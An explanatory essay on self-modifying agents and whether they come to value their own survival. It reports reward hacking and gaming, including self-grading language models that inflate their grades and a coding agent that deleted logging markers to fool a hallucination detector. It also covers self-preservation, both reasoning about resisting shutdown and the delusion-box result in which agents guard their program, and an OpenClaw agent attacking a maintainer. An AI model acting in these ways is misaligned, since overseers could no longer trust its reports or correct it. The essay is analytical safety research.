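# Self-modifying agents that give their own survival a value

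## What an agent can rewrite in itself

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change the goals or decision rules that govern its own later behavior. Researchers have studied such agents mainly through idealized models that try to accumulate reward, a number the agent receives at each step. A known weakness of these models is that an agent able to rewrite what counts as reward can set its reward to the maximum. It then rates all plans equally, including plans to protect itself. The agent might add a value for continued survival to prevent this indifference. It might also come to treat its own shutdown as neutral or even welcome.

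Some AI agents already in use can edit a description of their own goals. OpenClaw is open-source software that gives a language model a lasting memory and a set of tools. Each agent has a text file, SOUL.md, that holds its personality and values. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab. The default text, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, closes with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an invitation to update it. It also includes a request to tell the user about any change.

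In 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected the agent's code. The agent's anonymous operator later released its SOUL.md. It contained lines that are not in the template, including "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when they were added. In his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026; full copy in the AI Incident Database), Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction. He thought it most likely that the operator had seeded the file with several lines and the agent had added others. He had no logs beyond the agent's GitHub activity, so the self-editing remains unproven.

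Both versions of the file describe the agent's files as how it persists between sessions. Neither version instructs the agent to keep itself running, but the agent had the access to add that instruction in one sentence. Would an agent with that access give its own survival a value?

### Reward, value and utility

In the theory, an agent is simpler than a language model with a character file. It is a rule for choosing actions, called a policy. The agent acts, the environment returns an input, and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of these actions and inputs, and the policy uses the history so far to choose the next action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that supplies most of these models, every input includes a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number from what happens.

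Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, score a whole history with a weight that shrinks at each step of delay. Written for rewards, their sum is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts as 0.35 today; at $\gamma = 0.5$ it counts as 0.001. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

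An agent cannot observe future rewards, so it uses a value function to estimate the total discounted reward still to come from a given situation. A situation's value often differs from its immediate reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. The top rung gives no reward itself, but its value is high because the key lies beyond it. Agents trained on a reward function that also rewarded reaching the rung climbed up and stayed there indefinitely.

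A utility function scores whole sequences of events, including the agent's own actions. A reward function is the special case in which the score is the number the agent receives. A utility function can therefore give no credit for a high reward that the agent obtained by interfering with the reward's source.

### Five edits and their effects

Self-modification can be accidental. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer. They also discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A change's effect on later behavior depends on which quantity it alters. An agent of the kind defined above can alter five: the reward signal, the reward function, the value estimate, the utility function and the discount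 factor.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want it to push diamonds. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each of which determines whether that object earns +1 or −1. The agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. Another square stands for the user, who restores the intended settings whenever the agent passes. At the start, the settings are wrong and rocks earn +1.

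An ordinary reward maximizer sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collects both. A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how an edit would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user and both reward settings and keeps pushing rocks. A hedonistic agent instead judges a future by the utility function it will have then. An edit to the reward function changes what the agent pursues from then on and can lead it to undo work it has already done. For example, an agent that has filled the goal area with rocks may start removing them once only diamonds are rewarded. In the extreme case, the edited function returns the maximum reward whatever happens.

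An agent can also edit its reward signal without changing the reward rule. It can alter the number after the rule produces it, or feed the rule false data, so that an empty goal area registers as full of diamonds. The same 2021 paper cites a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current and neglected food and sleep. After such an edit, the original task no longer guides the agent's behavior, but the agent has a reason to protect the channel that carries the false signal. In the broad sense, wireheading covers both this edit and the previous one, because in each the agent raises its own reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure.

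Rewriting the utility function gives an agent the widest scope to change its behavior. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that any policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum score exactly when the latest action matches that policy. An agent that can install any utility function can therefore give its later self any pattern of behavior. It could, for example, add a survival term, which rewards continued operation for its own sake. On the grid, such an agent would score points for every step it was still running, whether or not there was a diamond in the goal area.

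Editing the discount factor changes how much an agent weighs future rewards, but not what it finds good. An agent that lowers its discount factor can therefore stop protecting its future while its preferences stay the same. For example, suppose a precaution reduces reward by 1 now and prevents a loss of 5 ten steps later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, preventing the loss is worth 1.74 now, so the agent takes the precaution. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it is worth only 0.54, so the agent doesn't.

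### Why an overwritten value estimate drifts back

The value estimate is a forecast of reward, and raising it brings in no extra reward. Suppose an agent starting in a certain state collects a discounted total reward of 5 on average, but overwrites its estimate for that state with 10. The agent immediately prefers this state to another that it correctly rates at 7.

Learning then undoes the edit. A typical learning rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way, called the learning rate, toward the value the agent observes. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target of 5, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate goes from 10 to 9.5 to 9.05, and after $n$ updates it is $5 + 5 \times 0.9^n$. It falls below 7 at the ninth update, when the agent goes back to the better state, and is about 5.6 after 20 updates.

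The correction can be much slower. Many learners have no fixed target and build one from the next reward plus their own discounted estimate of what follows. If the state leads back to itself, the inflated estimate becomes part of its own target. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each update then removes only a hundredth of the error, and the estimate is still about 9.1 after 20 updates. It eventually comes down as long as the agent keeps visiting the state and learning.

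Both conditions can fail. The agent could set its learning rate to zero as well. Or it could mark a state down instead of up, in which case it stays away and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Shutdown is a peculiar case of the same kind. No input reaches the agent afterwards, so within a single agent's life experience can never correct the value it has attached to shutdown itself. (Designers who train a system over many runs can supply that correction from outside, by recording how each run ended.)

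### Shutdown, and three reasons to avoid it

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. The lack of actions follows from the lack of inputs, because a policy needs a history that ends in an input before it can return an action. Shutdown means the same thing here. A pause does not count, and neither does the end of an OpenClaw session if a later session continues from its record.

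The definition leaves it ambiguous how to interpret the agent's forecasts when a hypothesis about the world predicts the start of a history and then nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that theorists have sometimes interpreted this gap as a chance of death, and argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance of what comes next. An agent that scores whole histories must also score these truncated ones, and the two interpretations suggest different ways to do it.

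Most of the literature on shutdown concerns an instrumental reason for avoiding it, namely that it would prevent the agent from achieving another goal. Marklund and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as an inequality in which the agent favors continuing when the expected value of a policy that keeps it running exceeds that of a policy that accepts interruption. The inequality can reverse, for example when the task is complete, another system can take over, or the criterion itself favors authorized interruption. Even if the agent prefers to continue, the preference makes no difference unless some available action would affect the interruption.

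*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds an objection about agents with several goals. If the goals have different weights, the fact that survival helps with one of them does not show that it helps with the whole set. For example, a machine may be built to fetch coffee and to stop when asked, with more weight on stopping. When asked to stop, it has an instrumental reason to stay on but a stronger reason to stop.

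A survival term gives an agent a terminal reason to avoid shutdown, meaning that the agent scores shutdown as bad in itself. While there is work left, this agent may behave identically to one with only an instrumental reason. Once the work ends or a replacement takes it over, only the terminal reason remains. The extreme case is the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep running with its program unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give computer viruses as a very simple example.

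Fear is an emotion, and a person can fear death while sincerely judging that it would be no loss. The value an agent assigns to its own survival is a term in a sum, with no such feeling attached. The field's vocabulary can obscure this difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that Steve Omohundro's phrase "basic AI drives" refers to proposed tendencies of behavior, not to biological instincts or demonstrated subjective motives.

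Observed behavior rarely shows why an agent resists shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the resistance to deactivation in recent experiments to goal pursuit combined with tools and situational awareness, not to a survival instinct. *Existential Indifference* (2026) interprets one study of a capable system as showing that the system assigned positive utility to its own continued operation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is more cautious than either. It had a small language model choose between KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios, and it holds that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. That caution seems right for the larger experiments too, unless the experimenters also vary whether the agent has anything left to do.

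"Valuing anticipated shutdown" here means giving shutdown a score in advance, which may make it a loss, a matter of indifference or a gain. An agent will give up other rewards to prevent shutdown if it scores it as a loss, or to bring it about if it scores it as a gain. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown itself still has an instrumental reason to avoid it, which is why *Existential Indifference* proposes to remove self-preservation both as a final goal and as a subgoal derived from others. A score of zero doesn't guarantee indifference either, since Martin and colleagues show that its effect depends on whether ordinary rewards are above or below zero.

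Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for the hedonistic agent that has set its own utility to the maximum. In the worst one, it acts only to survive and keep enjoying its deluded rewards. In a milder one, it is indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

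## Why a self-set maximum reward leaves nothing to plan for

The collapse argument predicts that an agent able to set its own reward to the maximum will do so, and will then have no reason to prefer any plan over another, including a plan to stay in operation. It has four premises:

1. The agent can rewrite its reward function.
2. It judges a rewrite by the score it will receive afterwards, under the new function.
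3. A function that returns the maximum whatever happens scores at least as well as any other.
4. Once that function is in place, every plan has the same score.

The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* gives a popular version of this argument. It asks why a superintelligent machine would turn the world into paperclips for reward when it could just raise the reward number. It predicts that such a machine would "brick" itself, meaning that it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in anything else. Designers could put the reward function behind safeguards, but a more capable agent would break through them and end up in the same state.

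One reply draws on the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's habits during training and need not be something the trained agent wants. An agent that doesn't want reward could know exactly how to set it to the maximum and have no interest in doing so. The collapse argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise. The third and fourth premises are close to arithmetic, and the first depends on what access the agent has.

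### The chess agent that submits "return 1"

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the argument with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types a move such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer wants the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent replace its own utility function by typing a command. The agent changes the function to "return 1". From then on, every position has the highest possible utility, whether the agent is winning or losing.

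In the formal model behind this example, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent may pick any function with values between 0 and 1, at any time and without penalty. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates what an agent can do. They chose it because they mainly wanted to find an agent that declines harmful edits even when all edits are available. The assumption is a limitation for the collapse argument, because the model assumes that argument's first premise.

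The second premise is the definition of the hedonistic agent. Suppose the agent has history $h$ and considers an action $a$ that installs the utility function $u_{\text{new}}$. The agent gives this action the value

$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{new}}(h') + \gamma V(h')\,\right]$$

where $h'$ is the history once the environment has replied, $V(h')$ is the value of everything after that, worked out in the same way, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the replies the agent expects. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The unusual part is $u_{\text{new}}$, because the outcome of each step gets its score from the function that the agent installed during that step. If the current function did the scoring instead, and the chess agent foresaw how the edit would change its play, it would reject "return 1", because its later self would win fewer games.

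The paper's Theorem 14 shows that a policy that installs the constant function 1 at every step is optimal, whatever else it does. It receives a utility of 1 at every step, so its value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the upper limit on any discounted total. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 10. If the agent played chess without changing its utility function and received an average utility of 0.6 per step, the value would be only 6.

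Under the theorem, making the edit is strictly better for a hedonistic agent unless the agent is already certain of a utility of 1 at every step, in which case it gains nothing. The theorem also allows any move to accompany the edit, so a blunder scores as well as checkmate, which is the fourth premise stated exactly.

Better foresight would not remove a hedonistic agent's incentive to change its utility function. The paper's definition simplifies by having the agent forecast its later actions as if it would keep its present policy, although a new utility function would lead to new choices. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds for an agent that forecasts its later behavior correctly, because the incentive comes from which utility function is used to evaluate the future.

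### What the theorem leaves out

The model has no shutdown, since the environment responds to every action and every history goes on forever. It also has no outsider who could restore the old utility function, because Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. Yet in their chess example, the agent still has one job after the edit, which is to make sure that no one reverses it. That job does not follow from the theorem. Neither do the two outcomes they describe, an agent that lives only to keep its deluded rewards and an agent that does not care about being shut down. Deriving either outcome would require adding shutdown to the model and giving it a value.

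The result depends on whether "whatever happens" includes shutdown. Suppose the new function gives 1 for each step at which the agent is running and nothing after shutdown. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that shuts down after three steps collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, while one that runs forever collects 10. Plans that keep the agent running longer score higher, so it has a reason to protect itself. If the new function instead gives the maximum to every course of events as a whole, including those that end in shutdown, all plans tie and the agent has no such reason.

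Taken literally, the instruction "return 1" is closer to the first case than the second, because code returns 1 only when something calls it, and nothing calls it after shutdown. To guarantee itself the maximum reward in every outcome, an agent would have to write a function that also covers the histories in which it no longer exists.

### Indifference and short-sightedness

"Myopic collapse" describes an agent that has secured maximum reward now and so no longer plans for or protects its future. The term is not established, and it conflates two failures with different causes. If an agent's reward is constant, no event can change its score, so it is indifferent to what happens. An agent with a short horizon still has strong preferences about the present but neglects the future.

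In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would not give up 1 now to prevent a loss of 5 ten steps later. It would still take a precaution that required no sacrifice, because the discounted loss is greater than zero. It would also give up 1 to prevent the same loss at the next step, where it counts as 4. An agent with a flat reward has no losses to prevent, so it is indifferent even to precautions that require no sacrifice.

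Raising the discount factor makes a short-sighted agent take care of its future, but not one whose reward is always 1. For that second agent, raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of every plan from 10 to 100, so the plans remain tied.

The collapse argument implies a flat reward, but the same reasoning counts against a short horizon. Everitt and colleagues keep the discount factor fixed. Suppose a hedonistic agent could edit it, and judged the edit by the total reward it would then calculate. With a reward of 1 at every step, a higher discount factor would give a larger total, so the agent would make itself more far-sighted. If an agent that wireheads is also short-sighted, the cause is more likely to be its designers' choice of discount factor or the way they trained it.

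An agent that is indifferent between all plans may still act. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent breaks ties arbitrarily, so it might stop, but it might also repeat its last action, work through a list from the top or continue playing decent chess. The argument does not support the forum post's prediction that the machine will "brick" itself, because doing nothing is one of the tied plans and there is no reason given to expect it more than the others. There is also no reason given to think the agent's arbitrary choices will be harmless, particularly if it still controls powerful tools.

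### Whether planning stops when the reward is flat

Some commenters on the forum LessWrong think an agent that gave every outcome the same maximum reward would stop planning altogether. In their view, a reinforcement learner plans by comparing a plan with nearby alternatives and moving toward whichever brings more reward. If all of them bring the same reward, the agent has no direction to move in. A good model of itself might keep the agent from making this change, but it would not help afterwards, because the reward function in such a learner is the planning system itself rather than a component the planner consults.

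One reply was that some planners work toward states of the world and do not need a reward gradient. A route planner, for example, stores a destination and searches until it finds a path there. If an agent built around such a planner set its reward to the maximum but left the destination alone, it would keep traveling. It would stop only if the edit also changed the destination.

The two sides are each right about a different kind of agent. Theorem 14 concerns agents that make every choice by maximizing their current utility function, and a constant function gives them no basis for choosing one action over another. Many practical agents are guided by several things, including goals, value estimates and habits left by earlier training. Editing one of these does not automatically change the others, at least not immediately.

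A comment under the LessWrong post *Google may be trying to take over the world* suggests that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal reward-maximizing agent, might wirehead and destroy itself in the process. AIXI treats the world as something separate that sends it inputs, so it has no good way to represent its own hardware as part of that world. Its destruction would be an accident caused by this wrong model rather than by indifference, since the agent could make the mistake while caring a great deal about future reward.

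### The story of EURISKO's suicide

The best-known example of collapse is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University from 1976 on. It looked for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields from set theory to war-game fleet design. It stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so rules could change other rules. Each rule had a Worth, a rating from 0 to 1,000.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat as saying he would leave EURISKO running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. In this account, the program had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as highly as making productive discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

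Yampolskiy attributes the quotation to "Lenat, 1983". The passage is not in Lenat's main paper on the program, *EURISKO* (1983), which gives a different account. Lenat published at least one other paper that year, so the quotation may well be genuine. In the main paper's account, H59, one of the first rules that EURISKO created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not at first see what made it so good. He monitored the rule and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

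The journalist George Johnson told the same story a year later in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). In his version, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots. He described it as a heuristic that had "learned how to cheat".

H59 is a clear early case of wireheading, since it raised its own rating without discovering anything. It is not a case of collapse, because only one rule's rating rose. The other rules and concepts kept their different ratings, so EURISKO still had plenty to choose between, and nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it stopped working.

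The overnight story is closer to a collapse, but the reward still differed between actions. If errors counted against the program and inactivity could not produce any, doing nothing was the best available plan. The program would have had no reason to prefer inactivity if every action had earned the same reward. On this account, EURISKO had acquired a new goal that was very easy to reach, and achieved it.

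Lenat also reports a bug that bears more directly on self-preservation. EURISKO created a rule that said all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. The rule gave no value to its own survival and didn't account for the fact that it had to survive for the deletions to continue.

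H59 was harder to deal with. The rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could have reached any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. This removes the first premise of the collapse argument but not the others. The protection worked for EURISKO, but Lenat says the program's attempts to rewrite its own control code had always produced bugs. Yampolskiy expects the same method to work for early systems but fail for a superintelligent one, which could break the protection or persuade someone to remove it.

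### Language models that grade themselves

More recent evidence comes from language models that determine their own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a result that closely resembles Theorem 14. The result assumes that an agent can always get a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, while honest work earns at most $r < 1$ per step. Manipulating at every step gives a total discounted reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly on the first step reduces this total by at least $1-r$, even if the agent manipulates at every later step.

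This loss is the same for every discount factor, including zero. An agent that ignores the future has the same reason to manipulate its reward as a far-sighted one, which is further evidence that wireheading and short-sightedness are separate.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarized news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

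The runs differed in where the reward came from:

- In the Control condition the model gave an answer and received the external score as its reward.
- In the Honest condition it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect and the reward was still the external score.
- In the Selfgrade condition its own grade was the reward.

The models saw the same self-grading prompt in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so any difference between the two must come from the link between grade and reward, not from grading itself.

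The contrast was largest on summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. More than half of the inflation appeared even when it brought no reward, and Africa and Ting attribute that part to ordinary overconfidence. The link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

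Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and the expected reward for an honest attempt is low. Their formula is consistent with this. A model that grades itself truthfully gives up 0.8 if honest work earns 0.2, but only 0.1 if honest work earns 0.9.

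Some models abandoned the task, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right in the Selfgrade condition, even though correct answers no longer affected its reward. Africa and Ting think this suggests that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and little in the training pushed it to stop.

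The training method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and changes the model in proportion to the difference. Once the model gives itself the maximum reward of 1 every time, the average also approaches 1, the difference approaches zero, and the reward stops changing the model. The model then stops learning but keeps acting on whatever habits it has at that point.

The experiment shows that reward and performance can diverge when a model grades itself, but it does not show the indifference that the collapse argument predicts. A self-grading model still has to write down a high grade each time, so one option remains better than the others. The researchers made the grade the reward, and the models could not change that rule. The models also had no future to protect or neglect, since nothing they wrote could affect how long the run lasted.

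### A coding agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to real self-modification because it edits its own code. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of the same name. It keeps a collection of coding agents, has them rewrite their own code, and tests the new versions on programming problems instead of requiring a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 20% to 50%.

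Some of the agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run. The researchers then gave the system the goal of reducing these false claims and measured progress using markers that the agents' code wrote to a log whenever they used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers. The detector relied on those markers, so it found nothing wrong, although the original problem remained.

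This agent tampered with the information that the scoring rule received but did not change the rule itself. The underlying language model stayed fixed, and the agents could not edit the benchmark or the procedure that selected agents for further rewriting. H59 had more freedom, since it could initially reach all of EURISKO's code, but it used that freedom only to improve its own rating.

None of these systems installed a constant reward function and then kept running under it, so they provide no direct evidence of what an agent does after the edit. Language models in ordinary use are even less like such an agent, because they usually receive no reward while they work. An OpenClaw agent can write in its SOUL.md file that all outcomes are equally good, which would give it a new instruction to follow or ignore, but the file contains no reward function to set to the maximum.

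## How a survival drive can appear without being added

An agent that already receives the maximum reward still has a reason to protect itself if the reward ends when the agent does, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. Ring and Orseau (2011) reach this conclusion in two steps in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They first let an agent falsify its own inputs, and then let the world overwrite the agent's program. The second step adds a way for the reward to stop, which is absent from Theorem 14.

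Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because they could not give rigorous proofs throughout. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says their arguments for the first step are written formally but are not complete proofs.

### The delusion box

The delusion box is a hypothetical mechanism between the world and the agent's sensors that can change each observation before the agent receives it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any shortcut an intelligent agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

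The box changes the reward signal but not the agent's goals. Unlike the collapse argument, the box argument doesn't require a hedonistic agent. If an agent's present goal is a high number in its inputs, using the box achieves that goal. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine would use the box too, for the same reason.

They compare four agents that differ only in what they score and how they weight the future:

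- The reinforcement-learning agent scores the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and it prefers to get there sooner.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can.

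The first three agents use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent has to change only one number, so it still receives the rest of its observations unaltered. The goal-seeking agent must replace its observations with ones that signify success, and the prediction-seeking agent must replace them with a sequence it can predict. These two agents can then no longer observe the real world, which becomes a handicap once there are dangers to watch for.

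### When the agent uses the box

The agent does not know at first that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box after some exploration, and $r$ the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so trying is worth at least $P$ per step. If it ignores the box, it gets $r$ when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't. Trying is therefore certain to be better when

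$$P > P r + (1 - P), \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. It is one half for an agent that otherwise earns nothing, and about 0.91 for one that already earns 0.9.

These figures are upper limits. The calculation assumes that in a world without a box, a failed attempt earns nothing while honest work earns full reward, which is the least favorable case for trying. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any probability above zero would be enough. Hibbard adds that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent that expects less than perfect reward from honest work will eventually cross the threshold.

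The goal-seeking agent's threshold for using the box depends on how long each route takes, because the value of its goal halves with each step of delay. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world but the box could display success in seven, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{7-10}$, or one eighth.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes something close to the delusion box, built in software. Agents that approximate AIXI moved around grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, looking for a square that dispensed reward. One blue tile altered an agent's sensors so that every later input carried a reward of about $10^{16}$. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. The experiments tested whether agents would find the tile, and included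 no threat that they could defend it against.

### A program that the world can overwrite

So far the agent is immortal and has nothing to lose by deluding itself. A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), introduces mortality. There the agent can change its own code, while the environment can read the code but not write to it. The agent can therefore turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its utility, which is what Ring and Orseau first mean by calling an agent mortal. The paper tests agents with the "Simpleton Gambit", which offers an agent very high reward if it makes itself too simple to choose its own actions.

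In the delusion box paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. Each action has three parts: a program for the box, an action in the world, and a proposal for the agent's next program. The environment then returns the program that will run, so it can replace the agent's program even if the agent proposes to keep it. Only the program is at risk, because Ring and Orseau assume that an outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code the environment returns.

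The survival agent serves as a standard of comparison. It scores 1 at each step where its program is identical to the original and 0 at every other step. It may even give up exploring to stay safe.

### The equivalence with the survival agent

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with the survival agent in a special case, which rests on four assumptions:

1. Only two programs can ever run, the original agent and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action in the world, sets the box to give a reward of 0, and proposes itself as the next program.
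2. The box works, so the original agent can always set its reward to 1.
3. The agent's other inputs still contain the true reward and any further news from the world, so falsifying the reward hides nothing from it.
4. The agent already knows how its environment works and acts optimally.

The original program acts optimally, so it receives a reward of 1 whenever it is running, while the simpleton would receive 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is running, which is the survival agent's scoring rule. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, any given plan gets the same score from each, and they choose the same actions.

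The simpleton is not shut down in the sense defined earlier, because it still receives inputs and acts. But replacement has the same effect on the original agent's total reward as shutdown would, since the total stops growing.

This result depends mostly on the first assumption. If a third program could keep the box set to 1 without being able to plan, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by turning into it, as long as that program was equally safe from later changes. The survival agent would resist because it would score 0 from that moment on. The reward-seeking agent protects its own program only because its reward depends on it, so its reason for surviving is instrumental, even though it has no task left in the world.

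Ring and Orseau conclude more broadly that optimal reinforcement-learning agents with access to a delusion box can "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. They also think it reasonable to expect the same of agents that are still learning, at least in the limit. The argument establishes exact equivalence only for the two-program case. With more programs, it supports the weaker claim that the agent will resist any change that would lower its reward.

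A goal-seeking agent that uses the box loses the information it needs from the world to stay safe. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first reach a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Alternatively, it might pursue the real goal and leave the box alone, unless doing so were dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because every look at a complex world risks wrong predictions, but without looking it cannot see what might overwrite it.

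### Why the knowledge-seeking agent differs

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box. It wrote the box's program and already knows what will come out, so the output rules out no hypotheses about the world behind the box. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

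The knowledge-seeking agent still has a reason to survive, since an agent reduced to a simpleton learns nothing. To show that survival is not its whole aim, Ring and Orseau use a similar agent that scores 1 whenever an input differs from what it predicted. If the world replaces this second agent's program and then sends only predictable inputs, the score falls to 0, so the agent needs its program to score at all. But keeping its program intact is not enough, because an agent that stays safely in a place it fully understands meets no surprises and also scores 0. It has to explore something new, which sometimes means accepting a risk. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous" without changing its goal.

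Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that an agent of this type eventually behaves optimally for a certain class of horizons. He told Muehlhauser that the proof covers only deterministic worlds. In a noisy world, the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he conceded could well count as self-delusion. He said a newer version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, did not have this defect.

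Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking is too specialized for designers who want an agent to do something else. He proposes a utility function that scores the agent's learned model of the world rather than its raw inputs. Similarly, a person can judge that their dogs are content in the kitchen without seeing or hearing them, and would not think the dogs any happier after watching a film about happy dogs. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. Majha and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot that scores its beliefs about dirt might find where it stores those beliefs and edit them. If Hibbard's method works, the agent has no use for the box, but it would still have the ordinary instrumental reason to stay on while it had work to do.

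### How far ahead the agent looks

The strength of the drive depends on the discount factor. Take again the agent that gets 1 for each step at which it runs and nothing after shutdown. Let $q$ be the risk of shutdown at each step. The first reward counts as 1. To collect the second, the agent must survive one step, which has probability $1-q$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces its weight. Each further step multiplies by the same amount, so the value is

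$$1 + \gamma(1-q) + \gamma^2(1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-q)}$$

The risk of shutdown thus acts like extra discounting. Cutting it from 10% to 1% per step has very different effects on agents with different discount factors:

| Discount factor | Value at 10% risk | Value at 1% risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 0.16 |
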